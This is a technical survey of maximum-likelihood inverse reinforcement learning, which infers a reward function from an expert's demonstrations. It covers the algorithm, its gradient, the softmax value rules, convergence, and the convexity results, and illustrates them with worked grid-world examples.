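# Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning as a baseline for learning from expert demonstrations

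## Learning a reward from demonstrations: the problem and its terms

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (MLIRL) uses a model of the environment and a record of an expert's behaviour to find the reward function under which that behaviour is most probable. It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer what an expert wants, expressed as a reward function, from what the expert does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) named MLIRL in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* and compared it with six other methods.

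Learning a reward from demonstrations is useful because people can often do a task without being able to write down what makes a performance good. Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe that a reward is often easier to specify than the steps of a task, but that it is not trivial to write even for putting a peg into a hole using only camera pixels. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could put numbers on those trade-offs, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

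### A robot on a grid

A robot starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the opposite corner, with puddles in some of the squares on the way. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this situation with a set of states (the 25 squares), a set of actions (a move in each compass direction), the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

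A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its state value V(s) is the total reward that it earns on average from state s onwards, with each later step counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The action value Q(s, a) is the same total when the robot first takes action a and follows the policy only after that. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and its action values Q∗ satisfy the Bellman equation

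Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q∗(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

Most work on IRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a state or a state-action pair: r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). The puddle grid that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use as an illustration has three features (ground, puddle and goal), so its reward has three weights. Suppose these are −1 for a step onto dry ground, −5 for a step into a puddle and +10 for reaching the goal, that moves never fail, and that the run ends at the goal. The robot is two squares from the goal with a puddle in between. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, wading is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. Walking round takes four moves and is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58, so the optimal policy walks round. At γ = 0.8, wading is worth 3 and walking round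 2.68, so the optimal policy wades. The optimal policy therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the weights, which is one reason IRL methods usually take γ as known.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions that an expert took in them. "Expert" means only that the behaviour is optimal or close to it for some reward. Coverage is the extent to which the demonstrations include the states and actions on which the learned policy will be evaluated. A single walk across the grid covers only the squares along one route, which may be enough if the robot always starts from the same corner but far too little if it can start anywhere.

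### Recovering the reward, or only doing well by it

Researchers approach this problem with one of two easily confused aims. The first is to recover the expert's reward, or a usable substitute for it. The second, called apprenticeship learning or imitation, is to find a policy that does well under the expert's reward, regardless of what reward the learner infers. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues state both aims and treat the first as a means to the second. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), write that the reward can also be "a goal by itself", for instance when the purpose is to learn someone's preferences.

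A learner can imitate an expert well without finding the expert's reward. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one author drove a simulated car for two minutes in a "nice" style, which meant avoiding collisions above all and preferring the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The learned controller divided its time between the lanes much as the driver had. Both spent about 60% of the time in the right lane, and the controller spent 23% in the middle lane and 9% in the left, compared with the driver's 20% and 13%. But the learned reward weights were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, so they barely reflected the driver's preference for the middle lane over the left. Abbeel and Ng claim a guarantee only for the policy's performance, not for the weights. A test that scores a learned policy by the reward it earns therefore measures imitation,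 and good scores on it are weak evidence that the weights are right.

### Why not just copy the actions?

Someone who needs only a policy can use behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded state-action pairs without learning a reward. In its simplest form, the learner counts how often the expert took each action in each state. If the expert went east on three of four visits to a square, the policy goes east there three times in four. Counting gives no estimate for a square the expert never visited. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first released in 2007), Neu and Szepesvári point out that a great many states in a large environment will be unvisited unless the number of samples is enormous.

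Vroman (2014), the first author of the 2011 paper, goes further in the doctoral thesis *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and says that direct copying does not generalise to regions that nobody has demonstrated. That seems too strong, because a cloned policy generalises whenever it treats different states alike. Abbeel and Ng tested two such policies on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried reward. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Both policies used a single rule for each block, while a third baseline repeated the expert's action on any square where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. With few demonstrations, the block-wise policies beat this plain copying, but they never reached the expert's level because one rule per block is too crude to express good behaviour. The reward-learning method came close to the expert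 with far fewer demonstrations than any of the three baselines.

That result reflects how much each method has to learn. A full policy for this grid needs an entry for each of 16,384 squares, while the reward needs only 64 weights. Once the weights are learned, planning gives actions for the squares the expert never crossed. The comparison favoured reward learning, however, because the true reward was an exact weighted sum of the features the algorithm received, and the algorithm had an exact MDP solver.

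One reason to learn a reward is that it has fewer parameters than a policy. Another is that it can remain valid when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a change in transition noise, which is likely to make a learned policy unusable but leaves the reward unchanged. If someone waxed the floor under the puddle grid, an agent whose policy skirts the edge of a puddle would slide into it. The penalty for puddles would still apply, and a planner that accounts for the wax could find a wider route. A person can also read a reward's three weights and object to one of them, which is harder to do with a policy's table of 16,384 actions.

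Despite these advantages, IRL requires the learner to know or estimate the transition probabilities. As Neu and Szepesvári concede, IRL methods also have to solve an MDP many times, which behavioural cloning never has to do. The learned reward transfers only to the extent that it is correct. If no demonstration had any bearing on puddles, the planner will rely on a guessed puddle weight.

### Too many rewards fit

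Even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy does not settle the reward. The plainest case is a reward of zero everywhere: no policy earns more than any other, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this degeneracy as a key issue and characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is called a₁, and write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁ and Pₐ for the matrix under another action a. In the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, gives it, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when the vector R of state rewards satisfies

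(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires that, in each state, the expert's action lead on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero in every state satisfies the condition because it makes the left side zero. Any constant reward also satisfies it in a process that never ends, because all states then have equal value. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of any two solutions.

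Many sensible rewards remain after the absurd ones are ruled out. In the puddle example, suppose the ground weight is −1, the goal weight is +10, γ is 0.9, and the expert walks round. Wading is worth the puddle weight plus 9 and walking round is worth 4.58, so any puddle weight of −4.42 or less explains the choice. An expert that mildly dislikes puddles and one that considers them lethal would give the same demonstration. They would behave differently only in another situation, such as one where the way round is twenty squares long. Identifiability is the question of whether any amount of data could single out one reward, and it has formal answers.

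### How the early methods chose

Every IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell preferred a reward that separates the expert's action from the next best one as much as possible, and they penalized large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. Both preferences can be expressed in a linear program. They are heuristics, and the data provide no evidence that the expert's real reward has either property.

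Abbeel and Ng found a way round the choice. For a policy π, let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. With a linear reward the value of the policy is w·μ(π), where w is the vector of weights. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less, including the true one, which the learner never needs to know. This is feature matching. The number of demonstrations that suffices for it depends on the number of features k and not on the number of states: with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

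m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The bound is loose. It requires about 100,000 demonstrations for the grid experiment's 64 features and γ = 0.99, with an error of a tenth of the largest possible value and δ = 0.05. In the experiment itself, only a few demonstrations were needed to approach the expert's performance.

Neu and Szepesvári objected that closeness in feature totals depends on the units of the features. If one feature is measured on a different scale, the same small gap can mean a large loss. Their alternative, policy matching, adjusts the reward until the resulting policy chooses the same actions as the expert in each state, with most weight on the states the expert visited most. To make the fit smooth, they used a softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better actions are likelier but none has probability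 zero. On a ten-by-ten grid with noise added to the features, the average distance from the expert's policy was 0.016 for the best version of policy matching and 0.247 for feature matching. However, of the two methods, only policy matching is designed to minimise that distance.

The other two approaches use probability. Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge about the reward with evidence from the expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over rewards. This distribution can leave several rewards plausible, and it measures the uncertainty between them. Work on this approach continues. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a new sampling algorithm and compares it with Ramachandran and Amir's original one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), kept the requirement that features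 match. Because many different behaviours can meet this requirement, they chose the most random distribution over whole trajectories that does so. As Vroman describes it, two plans with equal reward are then equally likely, and a plan with more reward is more likely.

If the expert is assumed to choose at random but favour better actions, some rewards explain the demonstrations better than the all-zero reward does. Under the all-zero reward every move has the same value, so a softmax robot picks each of the four directions a quarter of the time, and a particular eight-move walk across the grid has a probability of one in 65,536. A reward that favours the goal makes the same walk far more probable. MLIRL relies on this difference in probability and adds neither a prior nor a matching condition. Vroman notes that Russell sketched a maximum-likelihood version in 1998, then set it aside for the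 linear programs of 2000.

MLIRL's simplicity makes it a useful baseline for testing whether an added ingredient improves learning. Suppose a researcher gives the robot, besides the demonstrations, a written rule about the order in which it must visit certain squares. To credit the rule with an improvement, the researcher needs a comparison run with the same demonstrations, features and transition model but without the rule. A copier that acts at random on every unfamiliar square, like the one in Abbeel and Ng's grid, loses to almost any method that generalises, so beating it would be little evidence that the rule helps. MLIRL already generalises through its features, so an improvement over it is harder to achieve and easier to interpret.

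## How maximum-likelihood IRL fits reward weights

MLIRL starts with a guess at the reward weights, computes how someone with those weights would behave, and calculates how probable the expert's recorded actions would then be. It changes the weights slightly in the direction that raises this probability, then repeats the process with the new weights. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1 of their paper.

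### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 takes an MDP without its reward, the features φ, and the demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_N, each with a weight wᵢ for how often it occurred. The user also chooses a number of passes M and a step size αₜ for each pass. The reward weights θ start at random values, and each pass has four steps.

1. Compute the value of every action under the current weights: Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), where V(s) = Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a).
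2. Turn the values into a softmax policy: π(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of the demonstrated actions: L(θ) = Σ wᵢ Σ log π(s, a), where the inner sum runs over the state-action pairs in demonstration ξᵢ.
4. Move the weights uphill: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ∇L(θₜ), where the gradient ∇L lists how fast L rises with each weight.

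The first formula matches the Bellman equation for an optimal policy, except that MLIRL replaces the value of the best next action with an average over the values of all next actions, giving likelier actions more weight. The learner therefore models an expert who will continue to make occasional poor choices.

The values in step 1 and the policy in step 2 depend on each other, so value iteration starts from rough values and repeatedly sweeps through the states, applying both formulas to each one. In Vroman's version, the starting value of a state is its immediate reward. The 2011 paper used 100 sweeps in every pass.

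Step 3 uses logarithms because the probability of a whole demonstration is a long product, which a logarithm turns into a sum. The product also includes the environment's transition probabilities. These do not depend on θ, so the learner can drop them from L, but it still needs them to compute Q.

The temperature parameter β (strictly, an inverse temperature) sets how closely the expert's choices follow the values. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches always taking the best action. The puddle values worked out earlier were 4.58 for walking round and 4 for wading. With these values, walking round is only 1.3 times as likely as wading at β = 0.5, the setting in the 2011 paper, and 18 times as likely at β = 5.

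MLIRL does not estimate β, and could not estimate it separately from the weights. Doubling every reward weight and halving β doubles every action value but leaves every product βQ, and therefore the policy, unchanged. Fixing β therefore only sets the scale of the weights, so a weight of −5 on puddles means little without the β used to fit it. Vroman's thesis uses a β of 0.75 where the 2011 paper used 0.5, which by itself would shrink the best-fitting weights by a third and change nothing else.

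### A dry road and a muddy one

A case with one decision is small enough to solve by hand. From a junction, two roads of equal length lead to the same goal, one dry and one muddy. Let w be the weight on mud, let G be the discounted value of reaching the goal, and set β = 1. The dry road is worth G and the muddy one w + G, so the probability of taking the muddy road is

π(mud) = exp(w + G) / (exp(G) + exp(w + G)) = exp(w) / (1 + exp(w)).

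G cancels, so an expert who badly wants to reach the goal and one who does not care about it would choose the same way at this junction. The learner therefore cannot learn anything about the goal's weight from choices there, however many it observes. Algorithm 1 would return its random initial goal weight.

Suppose the expert takes the dry road in nine of ten choices. The log-likelihood is L = 9 log π(dry) + log π(mud). Its slope with respect to w is 1 − 10π(mud), the observed number of muddy choices minus the number expected under the current weight. The slope is zero when π(mud) is one tenth, so w = −ln 9, or about −2.20.

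If the expert takes the dry road all ten times, the log-likelihood becomes −10 ln(1 + exp(w)), which keeps rising as w falls. A weight of −10 fits better than −5, and −20 fits better still, so the best estimate is minus infinity. This problem is well known in logistic regression, where statisticians call it separation. It is awkward for learning from experts because it is more likely to arise when the expert is more reliable. Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017) warn in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* that the fit may need regularisation for this reason. They use MLIRL as the baseline for a method that adds a written task description.

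Regularisation usually means subtracting a penalty for large weights. If the expert takes the dry road ten times out of ten and the penalty is w²/2, the best weight satisfies −w = 10π(mud), which gives w ≈ −1.63. The fitted policy then takes the muddy road 16% of the time, although the expert never did. With a hundred dry choices out of a hundred, the same penalty gives w ≈ −3.36, and more dry choices would push the weight down without limit. The fitted weight depends heavily on the penalty and the amount of data, so it does not measure how much the expert dislikes mud.

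Algorithm 1 has no penalty. Its weights stay finite because it stops after M passes, so the choice of M helps limit their size, as a penalty would. If all ten of ten choices are dry, a mud weight that starts at zero with a step size of 0.1 would reach about −4.6 in 100 passes and about −6.9 in 1,000. Vroman writes that she tried several values of M in the thesis's main experiment and kept the one with the best results.

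### The gradient

The slope at the junction is a special case of a general formula. Write Dₖ(s, a) for the response of an action's value to the k-th weight, meaning the rate at which Q(s, a) rises as θₖ rises. The logarithm of the softmax policy is βQ(s, a) minus log Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), and differentiating both parts gives

∂L/∂θₖ = β Σ wᵢ Σ [Dₖ(s, a) − Σ π(s, b) Dₖ(s, b)].

Each demonstrated action contributes to the gradient for a reward weight. Its contribution is the change in the action's value as the weight increases, minus the average change across all actions in that state, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The contribution favors raising the weight if doing so would increase the value of the expert's action by more than this average. If raising the weight would increase the value of every action equally, as with the goal weight at the junction, the contribution is zero.

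The responses obey a Bellman equation of their own, because a weight affects an action's value both at once and through everything that follows:

Dₖ(s, a) = φₖ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) ∂V(s′)/∂θₖ.

The last term takes some care. The value of a state is an average of action values, and a change in θₖ alters both the action values and the probabilities in that average. Putting the two effects together gives

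∂V(s)/∂θₖ = Σ π(s, b) [1 + β(Q(s, b) − V(s))] Dₖ(s, b).

Vroman's thesis presents the same calculation at greater length, in a version that updates the responses and the values in the same sweeps. After 100 sweeps, the learner has the exact gradient of the likelihood defined by those sweeps.

Wen and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the policy barely changes for small changes in θ and treating it as constant when they differentiate Q. The square bracket then becomes 1, and Dₖ(s, a) is the discounted amount of feature k that the agent can expect to collect by taking action a and following the policy afterwards. For the puddle feature, this is roughly the expected number of puddle steps. The learner can find these amounts for a given policy by solving a set of linear equations.

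The term they drop can be large enough to change the sign of a derivative. At the junction with the fitted mud weight of −2.20, consider the derivative of the value of arriving there with respect to that weight. With the policy held constant it is 0.10, because the agent takes the muddy road one time in ten, but the full formula gives −0.10. Making the mud slightly less unpleasant leads the agent to take it more often, and under this model those extra mistakes lower the value by more than the milder penalty raises it. The simplification is harmless at the junction itself, since no choices remain after it, but it can cause errors when the learner fits earlier decisions.

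One published test found that the simplification did not worsen the recovered policy, but the test does not address this problem. In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) fitted rewards for a simulated sailing task with two versions of the derivative. One used a step-by-step recursion, and the other held the policy fixed and inverted a matrix. Both recovered a policy exactly as good as the expert's, and 100 passes took 332 seconds with the recursion and 53 seconds with the fixed policy. A crude version that ran only one step of the recursion did equally well in 35 seconds. However, Ratia and colleagues compute action values with the ordinary maximum and use the softmax only to score the expert's actions. A small change in the weights usually leaves the best action unchanged, so holding an optimal policy fixed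 loses nothing except at ties, and their two formulas should agree. Wen and colleagues instead hold fixed a softmax policy, which shifts with every change in the weights.

### Two ways to value the next state

Most later work replaces the averaging rule of 2011, known as the Boltzmann-weighted average, with a different one. In Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, the expert maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The value of a state is then the log-sum-exp of its action values:

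V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)).

In both versions the policy is a softmax of the action values, but the two define those values differently. The junction shows the difference, with β = 1 and a mud weight of −2.20. The goal is left out because it adds the same amount to every row.

| Rule | Value of the junction | Response to the mud weight |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-weighted average | −0.22 | −0.10 |
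| Log-sum-exp | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Suppose an earlier fork offers a choice between the junction and a single dry road to the same goal. The single road is worth 0 under either rule. The average makes the junction worse than the single road, because the agent expects to sometimes go into the mud. Log-sum-exp makes the junction better, because each extra option adds value, even a poor one. The average therefore explains an expert who consistently avoids the junction more easily than log-sum-exp does.

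Economists interpret the softmax in a way that justifies a bonus for having more options. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this interpretation to models in which people always choose what is best for them but know things that the observer does not. A driver may take the muddy road because the dry one has a traffic jam that day, which looks like chance to the observer. If the unseen influences have a particular bell-like distribution, called extreme value, the softmax and the log-sum-exp rule both follow. Having two roads is then better than having one, because the driver can pick whichever is better that day. In the 2011 model, by contrast, the randomness is error, and the expert plans around it. Which interpretation is correct depends on the expert, but choosing a formula means assuming one in advance.

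With four possible moves and β = 0.5, log-sum-exp can add a bonus of as much as ln 4 / 0.5, or 2.77, at every step. If a step on dry ground costs 1 and γ is 0.9, wandering forever could be worth as much as 17.7, more than a goal worth 10. A learner that uses log-sum-exp would fit different weights to compensate for this bonus, so fitting and planning should use the same rule.

Log-sum-exp simplifies the gradient. Its derivative with respect to each action value is exactly that action's softmax probability, so the simplification that Wen and colleagues make for the average would be exact here. The gradient reduces to the expert's discounted feature totals minus those of the current policy. Zeng and colleagues derive this form and also prove that, for linear rewards, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum.

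### Does the 2011 rule converge?

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether value iteration with the Boltzmann-weighted average converges, and Vroman raised the question again in a 2014 thesis. Their calculations did not depend on the answer, because they ran 100 sweeps from a fixed start, which always produces a definite result.

Value iteration converges to a single answer if each sweep brings any two sets of values closer together. Log-sum-exp guarantees this when γ is below 1, because adding a constant to every action value adds the same constant to the state's value, and raising one action value never lowers the state's value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) uses a similar argument in its proof for action values. The Boltzmann-weighted average has the first property but, as the muddy road example showed, lacks the second.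 Raising an action's value lowers the average when that value is more than 1/β (2 units of reward at the 2011 setting) below the average.

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the missing property does cause trouble. They built an MDP with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98 that has two different self-consistent sets of values over a range of temperature settings. An action that lets the agent continue is worth more if the agent expects to choose well later, and the agent chooses better when it sees a wide gap between the values of its actions. An optimistic estimate and a pessimistic one can therefore both be self-consistent, and the starting values determine which one value iteration finds.

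On 200 randomly generated MDPs, value iteration with the average failed to stop within 1,000 sweeps in eight cases, and three of the MDPs had more than one solution. This partly answers the 2011 question. The average does not always lead to a single answer, and it is not guaranteed to converge, although the eight unfinished runs might have stopped later. Both outcomes were fairly rare on these MDPs.

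Two later results lessen this problem but do not solve it for MLIRL. In *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, Song, Parr and Carin (2018) proved that the values stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones even when they do not converge. The bound is tight only for large β. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, it allows a shortfall of at least 10.8, which is more than the whole goal reward in the puddle example. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves convergence to the optimal values if β grows without limit during value iteration. That works for finding the best policy, but MLIRL needs a fixed β because it models an expert who sometimes chooses badly.

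Asadi and Littman proposed a replacement called mellowmax and listed MLIRL among the methods that might benefit from it. Mellowmax is log-sum-exp averaged over actions, (1/ω) log((1/n) Σ exp(ωQ)), where n is the number of actions and ω takes the place of β. It always leads to a single solution, and it removes the bonus for having more actions. Value iteration with mellowmax stopped on all of the same 200 MDPs. However, a policy whose average value equals the mellowmax value needs a separate β for each state, which the learner has to find by solving an equation.

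Log-sum-exp also has a weakness, although MLIRL's usual assumptions avoid it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that without strict discounting, the log-sum-exp equation has no finite solution at low β in some MDPs, even though the best ordinary policy has a finite value. This happens in the wandering robot example at γ = 1, where the bonus of up to 2.77 per step outweighs the step cost of 1, so the total grows without bound.

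### One path across the puddle grid

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on their five-by-five puddle grid with a single demonstration, which takes a shortest route to the goal and avoids every puddle. MLIRL gives the goal the highest reward and gives puddles a lower reward than dry ground. The authors use the fitted weights to map the reward of every square. The fitted policy gives the demonstrated path a probability of 0.1662.

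A probability of one in six for an eight-move path works out at about 0.80 per move, against 0.25 for random moves. An expert who wanted only to reach the goal would also do much better than chance, but the probability would be split among all the shortest routes. Between opposite corners, any shortest route passes at least four squares where two moves lead equally directly to the goal. If the expert is roughly indifferent at each of them, no single route can have a probability much above one in sixteen. The fit reaches one in six because it also includes a preference for avoiding puddles.

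That last step is an interpretation. The authors acknowledge that the path might be just one of many shortest routes, and that the likelihood is highest if the expert is assumed to have avoided the puddles on purpose. Maximum likelihood treats a coincidence as a preference whenever this makes the data more probable, and a single path provides no evidence to the contrary. The same ambiguity appears in the paper's clustering experiment, which includes an expert who ignores puddles. After its first round, the algorithm assigned a probability of 0.3 that one of this expert's paths came from a puddle-avoiding expert.

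The full map of 25 rewards also overstates how much MLIRL learned from one walk. MLIRL learned three weights, and squares of the same kind get the same reward because they share the same features, even if the expert never visited them. The reward for an unvisited puddle is right only if the expert values all puddles alike, which the choice of features assumed before fitting.

The probability also could not have come close to 1 if other dry routes were just as short. The three features are the same for every dry square, so the fitted policy would divide its choices among those routes however large the weights became. Adding a feature for every square would remove that limit, because the learner could then give higher weights to the exact squares on the path. This would raise the likelihood, but the fitted weights would provide less information about what to do elsewhere.

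### What the method needs and what it costs

The learner needs the transition probabilities, discount factor, temperature parameter and features to fit the weights, and an error in any of these distorts them. Suppose mud slows people down, but the environment model treats the two roads as equally quick. An expert who avoids the mud only to save time will then appear to dislike mud itself. The learned weight will predict the expert's choices well on these roads but badly on a muddy shortcut.

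The features also limit which preferences the learner can represent. A weighted sum cannot represent an expert who values squares that are both red and striped but doesn't value either feature alone, since the weights on red and on striped would each have to be zero. Vroman's thesis addresses such cases with a modular version of the method, which moves each state's reward along the gradient and then fits a regression model chosen by the user, such as a decision tree, to the adjusted rewards.

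The other drawback is computing time, because every change in the weights means solving the MDP again. Rawat and Rust estimate that a sweep of value iteration takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. That is about 2,500 for the five-by-five grid with four moves. For a grid of 128 by 128 squares, it is about a billion, or a hundred billion for the 100 sweeps in one pass. Grids are an easy case, because each move leads to only a few squares and a planner can ignore the rest. Computing the gradient adds a similar calculation for every feature. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a situation. For example, ten levels each for position, speed, heading and fuel make 10,000 states.

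Vroman says each pass takes little computation, which is fair for the grids in the thesis, but warns that gradient methods can be very slow and may need more passes on larger problems. Zeng and colleagues reduce the computation by alternating between one step of policy improvement and one step of reward adjustment instead of solving the MDP fully. The policy follows the changing reward but is never fully optimal for it. The computation required by the older scheme still motivates new methods. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes the full solution inside every reward update as the computationally demanding part of classic IRL and counts alternating schemes like that of Zeng and colleagues as needing relatively little computation.

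## What has been proved about the fitted estimate

Most of what researchers have proved about MLIRL comes from its link to maximum causal entropy IRL. That method picks the most random policy among those whose expected feature totals equal the expert's, measuring randomness by the entropy of the action choices summed over the trajectory. Its definition includes neither a reward nor a likelihood, but under certain conditions it leads to the same weights as MLIRL.

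The theory assumes the log-sum-exp rule for valuing states, not the Boltzmann-weighted average used in 2011. The examples below set β = 1 to keep the formulas short.

### Two routes to the same weights

Maximum causal entropy IRL has one constraint per feature, and any constrained problem of this kind has a dual, in which each constraint gets a price. Here the prices are the reward weights θ. At given prices the best policy maximises reward plus entropy, and that policy is the softmax with log-sum-exp values. Write J(θ) for the highest expected total of reward and entropy that any policy can reach, and F for the expert's average feature totals. The dual problem is to choose θ to minimise

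J(θ) − θ·F.

This is the expert's shortfall, which is the highest total available under the weights θ minus the reward the expert collected under them. The literature calls the problem min-max IRL because J is itself a maximum over policies.

Zeng and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood is this same dual problem when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the expert at the muddy junction takes the muddy road one time in ten, only one policy matches that frequency, and its entropy is 0.325. The best-fitting mud weight, −2.20, gives the expert's choices an average log-probability of −0.325, the negative of that entropy. The theorem as printed equates the two quantities without the minus sign, which must be a mistake, since a log-probability is never positive and the entropy of a choice among finitely many actions is never negative.

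Their likelihood differs from the 2011 one in two ways. It averages over everything the expert's policy might do, which amounts to having unlimited data. It also multiplies the log-probability of the action at step t by γᵗ, while the 2011 likelihood weights early and late actions equally.

### Separating choice from luck

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens with a finite set of demonstrations. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The log-sum-exp rule makes the log-probability of an action equal to Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state,

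−log π(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)].

Now add and subtract V(sₜ₊₁), the value of the state that the expert actually reached, and sum over the steps. The values in the middle cancel in pairs, and the value after the last step is zero. For a demonstration that starts in s₁, this leaves

−Σ log π(sₜ, aₜ) = [V(s₁) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + Σ δₜ, where δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)].

The bracket is the shortfall for this one demonstration. Each δₜ measures luck, meaning how much better the next state turned out than the expert could have expected when choosing the action. (A random starting state adds one more term of the same kind.)

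Luck averages to zero over many demonstrations whatever policy the expert follows, so with unlimited data the same weights maximize the likelihood and minimize the shortfall. If transitions are deterministic, every δₜ is zero and the two objectives agree on any dataset. They differ when transitions are random and the data is finite.

The single-loop algorithm of Zeng and colleagues moves the weights by the feature totals of an expert trajectory minus those of a trajectory from the current policy. This difference estimates the slope of the shortfall, so on a fixed set of demonstrations from a random environment, the algorithm fits maximum causal entropy IRL, despite having "maximum likelihood" in its name. The gradient in the 2011 algorithm, which compares the chosen action with the alternatives in the same state, does follow the likelihood of the recorded choices.

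### Where convexity fails

A function is convex if its value at the midpoint of any two points is at most the average of its values at those points. If a convex function is smooth, any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum, so a descent method cannot converge to a worse local minimum.

The shortfall is convex whenever the reward is linear in the weights θ. For any fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is a straight-line function of θ. J(θ) is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex, and subtracting the linear term θ·F keeps it convex. The luck terms δₜ need not be convex. V is convex for the same reason as J, but δₜ is one value of V minus an average of such values, and a difference of convex functions can curve either way. If the expert has no choices left after the chance event, V is a straight line in θ, and so is δₜ.

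Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps and two states, x and y. The expert starts in x and can take a sure route to y or a gamble that leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, one action earns a reward that depends on the state and the other earns nothing. The single demonstration takes the gamble, lands in y and collects the reward there. They evaluate the negative log-likelihood, which MLIRL tries to make small, at two pairs of rewards and at the midpoint between them. The decomposition splits each value into its two parts:

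| Reward in x, reward in y | Shortfall | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1, 3 (midpoint) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4, 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The shortfall dips at the midpoint, as a convex function can. The luck term rises by more than the shortfall falls, so the likelihood is lower at the midpoint than at either end.

The example disproves convexity but does not show that gradient ascent can get stuck. Raising the reward in x always raises the likelihood of this demonstration, so the gradient never vanishes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude only that it is unclear whether anyone can compute the maximum-likelihood weights efficiently when transitions are random, which seems right.

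The same demonstration also shows why someone might want to use the likelihood despite this. The expert passed up a sure route to y for a gamble that might lead to x, which is evidence of liking x, so the likelihood pushes the reward in x up. The shortfall pushes it down, because feature matching counts only the reward the expert collected, and the demonstration never reached x. In effect, feature matching treats the chance outcome of the gamble as part of the expert's behaviour. With many demonstrations, half the gambles would end in x and the disagreement would fade.

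### The convexity claim of 2017

Wen, Papusha and Topcu write in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* that the negative log-likelihood in their version of MLIRL is "smooth and convex in θ". The 2026 counterexample does not settle this claim because their setting is different. They value states by the Boltzmann-weighted average with no entropy term, and they use an infinite horizon with discounting.

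With log-sum-exp values and deterministic transitions, the unweighted negative log-likelihood stays convex under discounting if every demonstration runs until the task is over. The value terms no longer cancel completely, but the term (1 − γ)V(sₜ) that remains for each state after the first is convex. Because of these extra terms, the fit no longer coincides exactly with discounted feature matching, which is why Zeng and colleagues need the factor γᵗ.

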